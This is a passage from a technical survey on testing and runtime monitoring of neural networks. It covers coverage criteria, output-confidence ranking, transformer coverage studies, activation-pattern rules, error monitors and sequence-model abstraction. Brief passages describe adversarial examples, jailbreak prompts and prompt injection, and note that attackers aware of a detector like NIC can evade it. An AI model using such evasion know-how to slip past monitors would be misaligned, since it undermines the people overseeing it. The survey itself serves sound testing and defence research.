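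*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier favourable results. When a criterion divides activations into many small regions, adversarial examples are spread throughout those regions, while natural inputs are sparse. A search for adversarial examples will then find failures almost anywhere, and the researcher may attribute them to the coverage that rose during the search. The DeepXplore experiment fits this explanation, since its search for disagreement found slightly more failures without the coverage term than with it.

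Pei and colleagues defended that result by saying that the failing inputs were fewer but more varied. This defence concerns faults rather than failures, and their evidence about faults was weak. Yuan and colleagues blame the older criteria rather than the general idea of coverage. Their search guided by NLC found far more failing images than searches guided by neuron coverage, although it is unclear how much the hidden layers contributed. Ren and colleagues also note that *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* acknowledges positive effects of coverage criteria.

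### Ranking inputs by the network's outputs

None of these experiments asks whether a tester could find the same failures more cheaply from the outputs. A classifier already produces a probability for each class, and a low top probability suggests that it may be wrong. Feng and colleagues turned this into a ranking method in 2020. Their score, DeepGini, is one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities:

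DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σ p_c² over all classes c

If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. The score is about 0.10 if the probabilities are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The tester labels the inputs with the highest scores first. The method needs no training data, no activations from hidden layers and no settings, but it works only for classifiers.

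In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated Feng and colleagues' comparison of DeepGini with coverage and surprise. They wrote their own code and trained 100 copies of each network to measure the effect of chance. They compared DeepGini with 24 ranking methods based on neuron coverage, ten based on surprise and four based on other measures of uncertainty. One of those four is one minus the top probability.

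Weiss and Tonella also changed the test data. Instead of adversarial examples, they used ordinary test inputs and a second set that added realistically corrupted ones, such as blurred images and texts with typing errors. Adversarial examples favour methods that use the outputs, because many attacks stop as soon as a wrong class has the highest probability, which leaves the right class with almost the same probability. An image with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 has a DeepGini score of 0.4998, close to the maximum for two classes, so DeepGini finds it easily.

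They scored each ranking by the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n inputs, of which m fail and stand at positions r1 to rm in the ranking:

APFD = 1 − (r1 + … + rm) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

If two of ten inputs fail and the ranking puts them first and fourth, the APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.8. A random order averages 0.5. A perfect order scores one minus half the share of failing inputs, which is 0.9 here, so APFD can't reach 1 if any input fails.

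The results below give the APFD for ordinary inputs, then for the set with corrupted inputs. The coverage methods rank inputs by how much each input covers on its own, from most to least.

| Ranking method | Digits | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6% / 45.0% | 41.3% / 45.4% | 48.6% / 46.5% | 26.5% / 30.8% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 51.3% / 70.4% | 49.7% / 59.6% | 50.3% / 49.9% | 51.3% / 50.0% |
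| Mahalanobis surprise | 89.9% / 68.6% | 64.3% / 64.3% | 56.1% / 53.0% | 65.8% / 64.1% |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% / 69.7% | 76.7% / 71.5% | 61.2% / 57.9% | 66.2% / 65.2% |
| DeepGini | 98.2% / 87.8% | 86.4% / 72.4% | 70.9% / 68.9% | 73.5% / 68.9% |
| One minus top probability | 98.2% / 88.1% | 86.4% / 72.3% | 70.8% / 68.8% | 73.5% / 68.9% |

DeepGini beat both surprise scores in every column, though its lead over distance-based surprise on corrupted clothing images is less than one percentage point. The CIFAR-10 figures are low partly because about 31% of the ordinary images fail, which limits even a perfect ranking to an APFD of about 85%. Converted to AUROC, DeepGini scores about 0.80 on these images and distance-based surprise about 0.66, so surprise helps identify errors, but less than the class probabilities that DeepGini uses.

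Neuron coverage did worse than a random order in every column. The film reviews that activated the fewest neurons were the most likely to fail. Reversing the order would have scored 73.5%, the same as DeepGini, but a tester without labels could not know to reverse it. Strong neuron activation coverage helped only with corrupted digits and clothing. Corruption may push neurons beyond their training range, so that this criterion picks out the corrupted images, which fail more often.

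Converting surprise scores into coverage made them less useful for finding failures. On ordinary digits, rankings based on surprise coverage scored about 65% for the distance and likelihood versions, compared with 92.5% for the raw distance scores. A tester looking for failures wants the most surprising inputs first, but surprise coverage also increases when an input with an ordinary score fills an empty bucket.

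DeepGini took about one second to rank a set of digit images, while distance-based surprise took more than 17 minutes. But DeepGini's formula seems to add little to a simpler score, one minus the top probability. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between the scores. With only two classes, both always rank inputs in the same order, which explains their identical results on film reviews.

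The simple scores had less of an advantage when Weiss and Tonella used the rankings to choose inputs for retraining. On sets with corrupted inputs, retraining on DeepGini's choices improved accuracy over random choices by 0.89 percentage points for digits and 1.30 for clothing, compared with 0.80 and 1.41 for distance-based surprise. The two methods did not differ significantly. Ranking by multisection coverage with two sections led to accuracy 1.87 and 1.96 points lower than random choices did. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 and 10,000 sections, but these versions took too long to run 100 times, so the study doesn't show how well they rank inputs.

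This is strong evidence against using older internal scores to find failing inputs, but it doesn't cover every use of activations. DuFP, for example, beat the output-only methods in its comparison, though it uses labelled training data as well as activations. Weiss and Tonella also warn against trusting output probabilities in other applications, because adversarial examples can easily make those probabilities misleading. An attack that continues until the wrong class has a probability of 99% gives the input a DeepGini score of at most 0.02.

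### Coverage in transformer language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In 2026, Ren and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of neuron coverage on transformer language models. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which classify text; GPT-2 and Llama, which generate it; and T5, which combines both designs. These models have between 12 million and 7 billion weights, so all are small compared with the leading models of 2026.

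The models performed four classification tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also performed two generation tasks, translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues treated the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, and some intermediate values, as neurons. They averaged each neuron's value over all the tokens in a text, which can hide a strong response to a single word.

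They tested eleven versions of the criteria: neuron coverage at three thresholds, multisection coverage with three numbers of sections, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, causal coverage, NLC, and the form of NLC that ignores inputs that lower the score. They left out sign-sign coverage and several others because these took too much computation. Testing the eleven versions on Llama, BERT and T5 gave 33 cases for classification.

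**Errors compared with noise.** The first experiment bears on the claim about failures and controls for both size and alteration. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 adversarial versions or 5,000 noisy versions with similar changes that left the label the same. In one of their examples, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a pair of questions changed nothing, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the model's answer. These are the increases for models that generate text, in percentage points:

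| Criterion | Added by noisy texts | Added by adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Most of these scores are almost the same for the two combined suites, even though half the texts in one suite fail and none in the other do. Ren and colleagues report an average difference of 0.32% in their summary and 0.28% in their results, while the increases in their table average 0.23 percentage points. Any of these differences would be too small for a tester to tell the two suites apart.

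The small differences are not all due to chance. Of the 26 cases in which coverage still had room to change, 16 passed a statistical test, including causal coverage for all three model designs. But Ren and colleagues repeated each test five times and don't mention a correction for running many tests, so the individual results deserve some caution.

Two further experiments tested whether more varied test suites get higher coverage scores. In the first, Ren and colleagues expected 5,000 real texts to score highest, more than 5,000 noisy copies of a few texts to come second, and 5,000 such copies to score lowest. In the second, they expected 2,500 texts from one class to score lowest, 5,000 from the same class to score higher, and 5,000 divided equally between two classes to score highest.

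| Criterion | Variety: expected order | Class balance: expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Multisection coverage | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Boundary coverage | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Strong activation coverage | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| NLC, both forms | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Causal coverage | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All | 26 of 33 | 30 of 33 |

Neuron coverage failed mainly where it was already close to 100%. On the generation tasks, the scores followed the expected order of variety in 18 of 22 cases.

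These are the best results for coverage in the study, but they don't directly support any of the three claims, because a more varied suite doesn't necessarily contain more failing inputs. The test of variety also relies on the kind of ranking that Kim and colleagues dispute. The class-balance test has a clearer right answer, but counting labels is easier here too.

**Searching for failing texts.** To test the guidance claim, Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 more by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided searches kept a new text for further changes if it raised coverage.

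| Guide | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The paper's summary gives the gain as 4.56%, but its introduction gives 3.35%. The table supports the first figure, since the share of adversarial texts rises from 15.89% with random changes to 20.45% with the combined guide, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. Nothing in the results matches 3.35%. The combined guide found 29% more adversarial texts than random changes did. The 15 extra texts from neuron coverage alone could easily be due to chance.

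The improvement may come from repeated changes to the texts rather than from coverage itself. The random version apparently altered only the original texts, while the guided versions could alter a text repeatedly if each change raised coverage. Texts with more changes are more likely to make the model fail. The combined guide keeps a text if any of the three scores rises, so it probably allows the most repeated changes. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of altered texts, chosen at random.

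Random changes would produce the missing 456 adversarial texts after about 2,870 more attempts. If the 265 seconds are additional computing time, a random search that tries about 11 texts a second would find them in the same time.

For translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely a model's text matches a reference text. BLEU fell by 7.11% with random changes and by 10.65% with the combined guide, which took more than two hours. They argue that coverage is a weak but usually correct signal, and that repeated selection can strengthen it. They advise combining several criteria and using coverage to supplement other testing methods.

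**Jailbreak prompts.** A jailbreak prompt is written to make a language model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Such prompts are often long and unusual, for example when they set up a fictional role, so they may raise coverage even when the model refuses. A useful study would compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and with harmless prompts of similar length and style. Ren and colleagues leave to future research a related attack called prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text that a model processes.

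### Counting faults instead of failures

Weiss and Tonella treat every misclassified input as a separate fault, so their APFD scores measure how early a ranking finds failures. These scores can be misleading about how many distinct faults a ranking finds. Suppose one fault causes 90 failing inputs with top probabilities near 50%, and another causes ten with top probabilities near 99%. A tester who follows DeepGini and labels the first 90 inputs might find 90 failures but only one fault. A ranking that placed five failures from each fault in the first 90 would have a much lower APFD but reveal both faults.

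Wrong labels in the training data can cause confident errors of this kind, and surprise scores tend to miss those too. Weiss and Tonella suggest future work on the variety of the selected tests and on rankings that target particular root causes.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues came closer to testing the claim about faults in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, but their results favour measuring how varied the input images are, which can be done without activations from the network under test.

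Inserted faults are a more direct check, because the researcher knows exactly how many there are. Kim and colleagues compared a test suite of ordinary CIFAR-10 images with one of harmlessly altered images. The first detected 44 of 101 mutants (versions of the network with inserted faults) and the second detected 46, a difference too small to rank the suites. Guo and colleagues, whose survey covers papers up to April 2025, list the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

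## Activation patterns as rules and as checks during operation

An activation pattern records only whether each neuron is on or off. In a ReLU network, this is still enough to determine which linear formula the network applies. The inputs that share a pattern across all hidden neurons form a linear region.

Three hidden neurons have eight on/off combinations, but the example network can produce only six of them, because h1 and h2 are never on together. Two of the six occur only when x1 equals x2. The other four cover the rest of the input space:

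| Neurons on | Region | Score A | Score B | Label is A when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 − x2 | 0.5 | x1 − x2 > 0.5 |
| h1 and h3 | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 − 0.5 | x2 < 0.25 |
| h2 | x2 > x1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x2 − x1 | 0.5 | x2 − x1 > 0.5 |
| h2 and h3 | x2 > x1 and x1 + x2 > 1 | x2 − x1 | x1 + x2 − 0.5 | x1 < 0.25 |

Each of these regions contains inputs of both labels, so the pattern alone doesn't determine the label. But it reduces the question to one inequality, which a solver can check quickly.

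### A network as a branching program

Symbolic execution analyses ordinary software by running a program on variables instead of fixed inputs and collecting the condition at every branch. Together these conditions form the path condition, which describes all inputs that take the same path. A solver can then look for one of these inputs that produces an error.

In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) applied symbolic execution to image classifiers with a tool called DeepCheck. It translates each ReLU neuron into a branch with one path for on and one for off. The path condition of an image then describes the linear region that contains the image.

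The input (0.75, 0.2) activates only h1 and gets label A. If x2 stays at 0.2 and x1 varies, the path condition is 0.2 < x1 ≤ 0.8. Within that range, the label changes to B when x1 falls below 0.7, so changing only x1, to 0.69, changes the label. DeepCheck searches for the same kind of change in one or two pixels of an image.

DeepCheck uses the pixels' coefficients in the linear formula to decide which to try first. In one image of a 3, changing a single pixel could change the label given by a small digit classifier with 92% accuracy. DeepCheck ranked that pixel 21st of 784, while a scan from the top left corner would have reached it on the 346th attempt. The 39 highest-ranked pixels form 741 pairs, and 93 of them could change the label.

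Holding the pattern fixed makes the search feasible but causes it to miss every attack that switches a neuron on or off. Searching all the regions is infeasible for most networks, since even 30 ReLU neurons have about a billion on/off combinations.

### Rules that imply an output

Inputs from many linear regions may get the same label for the same reason. Property inference looks for a condition on a few neurons in one layer that is enough to guarantee an output, whatever the other neurons do. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines such a layer property, for a condition σ and an output property P, as:

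for every input x: if σ holds for the activations of layer l, then P holds for the output

In the example network, "h1 is on" guarantees neither label. But "h1 > 0.5 and h3 is off" guarantees A, because score A is then above 0.5 and score B is exactly 0.5. In a deeper network, one such rule can cover many linear regions, because neurons in earlier layers can still be on or off.

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that searches for these rules:

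1. Run a dataset through the network and record the activations of one layer, usually near the output, either as on/off states or as values.
2. Mark each input with the property of interest, such as the predicted class or whether the prediction is correct.
3. Train a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about single neurons, to predict the mark.
4. Turn each path through the tree into a rule if all the training inputs that follow it have the same mark.
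5. Test the rule on new data.
6. Try to prove it with Marabou, a solver that searches for an input that violates a stated property of a network.

Three rules for a digit classifier show how much the results vary. Precision is the share of matching test images for which the rule is right, and recall is the share of the relevant test images that match it.

| Rule for | Neurons used | Matching training images | Test precision | Test recall |
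|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified 2s | on/off states, layer of 32 | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| Correctly classified 5s | values, layer of 10 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| Wrong predictions | values, layer of 32 | 54 | 80% | 30% |

Marabou proved the rule for 5s in 15 seconds. For 2s, it ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three, taking 20 minutes in total.

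The quick proof is less impressive than it looks, because the layer of ten neurons appears to hold the class scores. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit below 1,800 for every other neuron except neuron 9, which is nearly the same as requiring 5 to have the highest score. The rule for 2s is more informative about the hidden layer, but Marabou could not fully prove it.

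The proofs also cover fewer inputs than the rules do. Marabou checks only inputs whose pixels and activations lie within the ranges found among the matching training images. If the proof fails, Prophecy restricts the layer to a single image's activations, and then restricts the input to that image as well. The last proof always succeeds, so a success means little unless the tester knows which stage produced it.

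Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using photographs of cars and trucks. They recorded 263,168 activations per photograph from one layer. On the test photographs, the rule for correct predictions had a precision of 66.99%. Their figures imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test photographs correctly, so calling every prediction correct would have given a precision of 67.1%. The rule for errors had a precision of 36.36%, compared with 32.9% for calling every prediction wrong. The researchers see potential in the rules, but with so many activations and only about 350 training photographs, a decision tree can easily find rules that fit by chance.

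### Patterns as specifications

Proving that a program is correct requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Nobody can write one for "this image shows a 1" in terms of pixels. Researchers therefore usually prove that the network's label for a known image stays the same when each pixel changes by at most a small amount. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) objects that such proofs never cover new images. The largest change used in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and any two images of the same digit in the paper's dataset differ by far more than that in at least one pixel.

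They propose specifying a class by the on/off states that its images share. For each neuron, they calculate the share of the class's training images that switch it on, and compare it with a setting δ:

- If the share is at least δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be on.
- If the share is at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires it to be off.
- Otherwise, the neuron may be on or off.

Suppose four neurons are on for 100, 99, 60 and 0 of a class's 100 training images. With δ = 1, the pattern requires the first neuron to be on and the fourth to be off. With δ = 0.99, it also requires the second to be on. The tolerance, 1 − δ, is the share of the class's training images that can be exceptions for each neuron. Raising it adds neurons to the pattern, which makes the pattern harder to match.

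Adding up their counts for the ten digits gives the effect on 10,000 test images:

| Tolerance | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 1% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 5% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 10% | 778 | 0 |

A tolerance of 1% loses about a fifth of the images, because an image has to meet the condition on every neuron in the pattern and each condition excludes different images.

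For the digit 1 and a tolerance of 1%, Marabou proved that every possible input that follows the pattern gets the label 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Both the proof and the 84% apply only to this digit, although the paper's summary gives the figure for the whole dataset. With no tolerance, the pattern covers 1,124 of these images but is too loose for the proof. Even among inputs close to one image, Marabou could then exclude only two of the nine wrong labels.

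Geng and colleagues also checked whether an input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. With no tolerance, they could construct such an input for every pair of digits, but with a tolerance of 1%, they proved that none exists.

On CIFAR-10, they combined patterns with limits on pixel changes. For three of seven images, with a tolerance of 10%, they proved that no altered image that follows the pattern and stays within 0.12 of the original gets one particular wrong label. That distance is ten times the smallest pixel change they tested, but an attacker can use an image that breaks the pattern. A system that relies on the proof must therefore check each input's pattern and treat any input that doesn't follow it as unverified.

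An activation pattern that requires fewer neurons gives a larger verified region, provided that the proof still succeeds. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest patterns with which a solver can still complete the proof. For large networks, the method can only estimate these patterns, because current solvers cannot carry out the proofs.

### Proofs about a faulty network

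A solver checks a rule against the network, not against the correct labels. In the faulty copy of the example network, score B is h3 − 0.5. A tool that mines rules from this copy could find "h1 is on and h3 is off, so the label is A". A solver can prove this rule because, under those conditions, score A is positive and score B is −0.5. However, the input (0.5, 0.4) meets the rule's conditions and gets label A, although the correct label is B.

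The network that learned to label every building under a clear sky as a palace has the same problem. Its pattern for "palace" might consist of neurons that respond to blue sky. A proof would then guarantee that the network labels a castle as a palace whenever the image activates those neurons.

Correct labels can expose such a rule, but when a rule and a label conflict, someone still has to find out which is wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that follows the pattern they mined for 1. They attribute the conflict to the dataset, because images like this one look wrongly labelled to people too. Mined rules can still help with debugging, since a developer can look at the inputs that satisfy a rule and check whether they share the right feature.

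### Storing the patterns of known inputs

A monitor checks the network while it is in use, when no one knows the right answers. The monitor that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed for self-driving cars needs no solver and no examples of errors:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again.
2. For each class, store the activation pattern of one late layer for every correctly classified image.
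3. Add all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons. The number of neurons that differ is the Hamming distance.
4. For a new image, look up its pattern in the set for the predicted class, and give a warning if it isn't there.

If the only stored pattern for three neurons is 001, then γ = 1 adds 101, 011 and 000, which each differ from it in one neuron. With 40 neurons, each stored pattern covers 41 patterns at γ = 1 and 821 at γ = 2. The monitor stores these sets as binary decision diagrams, a compact format that works in practice for up to about 200 neurons. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most strongly influence the class score.

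Their digit classifier was wrong on 1.19% of the validation images. Scaled to 10,000 images, their percentages give:

| γ | Warnings | Wrong predictions among them | False alarms | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 16% |

Raising γ removes most of the false alarms, but also most of the detections.

The monitor for a traffic-sign classifier covered 21 neurons and only the stop-sign class. At γ = 3, it flagged 4.58% of the images, and the classifier was wrong on 54.54% of those. These percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images, of which 11 were flagged and six of those misclassified.

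Cheng and colleagues stress that the monitor warns only when a pattern is missing from the stored set. That makes it easier to certify than a statistical detector, but a missing pattern does not necessarily mean that the network has made an error. The network can also be wrong when the pattern is stored. For example, it wrongly labels the adversarial example (0.72, 0.23) as B. The monitor would give no warning, because the training input (0.7, 0.25), which has label B, also activates only h1.

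**Ranges instead of on/off states.** A monitor can also warn when an activation falls outside the neuron's training range, the same range DeepGauge uses for coverage. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) covers both on/off states and ranges with a finer code, which uses several bits to record which interval an activation lies in. It also describes versions that tolerate small differences from the training inputs at an earlier layer. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the Hamming distance is harder to interpret with such codes. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four intervals from low to high, moving from the second to the third changes two bits, but moving from the first to the third changes only one.

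Range monitors can also make it possible to prove properties of a network that is too large to verify as a whole. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined a network from Audi that reads a camera image and suggests where the car should go next. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never steers far left". Since no formula describes a bending road in pixels, they trained a small classifier to recognise bends from the network's late activations. They then analysed only the last layers, assuming that the activations entering them stay within limits set by the training data. A monitor checks this assumption while the car is driving and warns when the activations leave those limits.

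They could prove the statement about steering far left, but not that the network never suggests going straight on when the road bends right. They suspect the network itself is the cause. The range between each neuron's lowest and highest activation was often too wide for a proof, so they also recorded the differences between adjacent neurons. For vehicles in neighbouring lanes, the added classifier did little better than chance, probably because the network discards this information before its last layers. The proof also does not cover bends that the classifier misses.

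### Why most alarms can be false

If a network is usually right, even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose it processes 10,000 inputs and gets 1% of them wrong. A monitor catches 60% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct predictions:

- true alarms: 60% of 100 errors = 60
- false alarms: 5% of 9,900 correct predictions = 495

Only 60 of the 555 alarms, or 11%, point to an error, and the monitor misses 40 errors. For an error rate e, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are true is:

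e × d / (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

If the classifier's error rate were 10%, the same monitor would raise 600 true alarms and 450 false ones, so 57% of its alarms would be true. At an error rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6% before half the alarms were true. A monitor that works well on a weak classifier can therefore raise mostly false alarms on a good one, even if its detection and false alarm rates stay the same.

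### Checking one layer against another

The monitors described so far each use a single layer. Some errors are easier to see as a conflict between layers, for instance when early layers respond as they would to a dog and later layers as they would to a bird.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, use such conflicts to detect adversarial examples. Their method learns what is normal from benign inputs only, so it needs no examples of attacks. It has two kinds of check, which they call invariants, after the conditions that programmers expect always to hold at a given point in a program:

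- **Value invariants** describe the usual activations of each layer. For every layer, NIC trains a one-class classifier, which learns the boundary around a single group of examples.
- **Provenance invariants** describe how one layer usually leads to the next. NIC attaches a new output layer to each hidden layer and trains it to predict the class from that layer's activations. It then learns which pairs of predictions occur in consecutive layers.

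In a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs, it may be normal for one layer to indicate a bat and the next a bird, since both have wings. A change from dog to bird would violate the invariant. For each new input, NIC calculates how well the activations fit each invariant, and a one-class classifier combines the results.

Ma, Liu and colleagues tested NIC on 11 kinds of attack and 13 networks, with 100 adversarial examples for each attack on each network. NIC detected all the altered digits and at least 89% of the examples in nearly every other test. When each kind of invariant was used alone, value invariants worked better against attacks that change many pixels slightly, and provenance invariants worked better against most attacks that change a few pixels a lot.

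NIC's false alarm rate on ordinary images was 2.4% to 4.2% for small images and faces, but 7.2% to 15.9% for ImageNet. The detection rates also apply only to attackers who don't know about NIC. On digits, an attacker with full knowledge of it needed changes 1.4 times as large and took 1,200 times as long to construct them. None of these tests included ordinary images that the network gets wrong, so they don't show how many of those errors NIC would catch.

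The study tests NIC against feature squeezing, a method that uses only the network's outputs. Feature squeezing compares the class probabilities for an image with those for simplified copies, such as one with fewer colours. It did very well against some attacks but detected only about 20% of fast gradient sign examples on CIFAR-10, whereas NIC detected all of them.

SelfChecker, a monitor by Xiao and colleagues, is designed to detect ordinary errors. For each layer and class, it estimates the density of the training activations, as likelihood-based surprise does. On a new input, each layer votes for the class with the highest density, and SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm if at least half of the selected layers disagree with the network's prediction. It then picks an alternative label by a second vote, among layers chosen for that purpose. If this label matches the network's prediction,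 SelfChecker cancels the alarm. The same comparison can also add an alarm.

SelfChecker chooses the layers for each class by trying every combination on a separate set of labelled images and keeping the one that best balances missed errors and false alarms. A 16-layer network has 65,535 combinations, and a 20-layer network has more than a million.

Over ten pairings of a network and an image dataset, SelfChecker caught 60.56% of the errors on average and raised false alarms on 2.04% of the correct predictions. Two pairings illustrate the effect of the error rate, again for 10,000 images:

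| Network and dataset | Errors | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, digits | 64 | 40 | 23 | 64% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 3,321 | 2,797 | 439 | 86% |

The false alarm rate is 0.23% on digits and 6.57% on CIFAR-100. An alarm is still more likely to be correct on CIFAR-100, because the network misclassifies a third of the images in that dataset.

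For driving video, Xiao and colleagues recast the task as separating normal from abnormal steering. SelfChecker caught 99.01% of the abnormal cases for Dave-2 and raised false alarms on 9.37% of the normal ones. Its published scores imply that only about one in three alarms was correct for Dave-2, and fewer than one in four for Chauffeur.

### Comparisons with output confidence

Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with three other monitors. The closest was ConfidNet, which caught 54.30% of the errors. It trains a second network on the classifier's internal features to estimate the probability of the correct class. None of the three monitors simply applies a threshold to the top probability. A tester would need to set such a threshold to give false alarms on 2.04% of the correct predictions, then count the errors it catches, to tell how much the layer votes add. Weiss and Tonella found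 that output probabilities ranked errors better than density-based surprise scores did, which is a reason for caution.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, July 2026) reports a comparison that appears to favour activations by a wide margin. The method treats a layer's activations as a signal, like a sound recording, and is applied to a ResNet-50 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At each of five points in the network, it computes 112 numbers from the strengths of different frequencies, a wavelet transform that separates coarse from fine variation, and statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network reads the five sets in order and estimates the probability that the ResNet-50's prediction is wrong. It trains first on natural errors, then on rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally on adversarial examples as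 well.

The detector had an average AUROC of 0.790 on natural errors, compared with 0.505 for the top probability. But this average comes from three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 (no better than chance) and 0.962. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks predictions, so a developer can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect at a given threshold.

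The weak baseline is another reason for doubt. Weiss and Tonella's CIFAR-10 results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80 for output probabilities, so a near-chance value for a more accurate network suggests a problem in the experiment. The detector's training and evaluation also both use errors from the validation set, so some of the test cases may have been in its training data.

The evidence that frequencies reveal errors is also weak. Arunan J measured how much the frequencies change from one layer to the next, and found an average of 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones. By the paper's measure of effect size, this difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.55. In the run that reached 0.909, removing the frequency features raised the AUROC to 0.958, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, the method reached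 only 0.519.

The results for DuFP, also from 2026, are better evidence that activations can improve on output confidence. But DuFP ranks inputs for a tester to label, and a monitor would still need a threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

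## State-transition models of sequence networks

A recurrent network reads its input piece by piece, for instance a sound recording slice by slice, and runs the same layers again for each piece. After each step it keeps a hidden state, which it combines with the next piece:

(new hidden state, output) = f(old hidden state, next piece)

Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, and each step halves it and adds the new input. The inputs 1, 0 and 1 produce the hidden states 1, 0.5 and 1.25. The inputs 0, 0.5 and 1 produce 0, 0.5 and 1.25. The last hidden state depends on all the earlier inputs, but it is the same in both runs, so recording it alone doesn't show which inputs produced it.

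*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes each run of a sequence network as a path through a limited number of states. A tester could instead unroll the network, treating its steps as the layers of one long feed-forward network, and measure neuron coverage. Du, Xie and colleagues object that the number of layers then changes with the length of the input, and that the same layer plays different roles for different inputs.

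### From hidden states to a Markov chain

DeepStellar builds its model from the training data:

1. Run the training sequences through the network and record the hidden state after every step.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and keep the first k.
3. Divide each of these k dimensions into m equal intervals. This gives a grid of m^k cells, and each cell is an abstract state.
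4. Replace every hidden state with its cell, and count the moves between cells.
5. Turn the counts into probabilities:

P(s to s′) = moves from s to s′ / all moves out of s

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Omlin and Giles had already used such a grid in 1996 to extract simple automata from recurrent networks.

Suppose there are two training runs, s1, s1, s2 and s1, s2, s3. Three transitions start at s1 and two of them lead to s2, so the probability of going from s1 to s2 is 2/3. The probability of staying in s1 is 1/3, and s2 always leads to s3. If a new run goes directly from s1 to s3, both states appeared in training but the transition did not, so a monitor that scored each hidden state separately would not detect it.

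### Comparing runs and measuring coverage

Du and colleagues measure the similarity of two runs as the number of abstract states that both visit, divided by the number that at least one visits. A second version counts transitions instead of states. The two training runs above have a state similarity of 2/3 and a transition similarity of 1/3. For recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", a speech recogniser's hidden states gave similarities of 0.71 and 0.64. Neither version depends on when or how often a run visits a state.

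DeepStellar also has five coverage criteria:

- **Basic state coverage** is the share of the abstract states seen in training that the test suite visits.
- **Weighted state coverage** gives more weight to states that occurred often in training. In the example, s1 and s2 account for five of the six recorded states, so a test that visits both has a weighted coverage of 83% and a basic coverage of 67%.
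- **n-step state boundary coverage** considers cells that no training run visited but that lie within n cells of a visited one, and gives the share of them that the test suite reaches.
- **Basic transition coverage** is the share of the transitions seen in training that the test suite takes.
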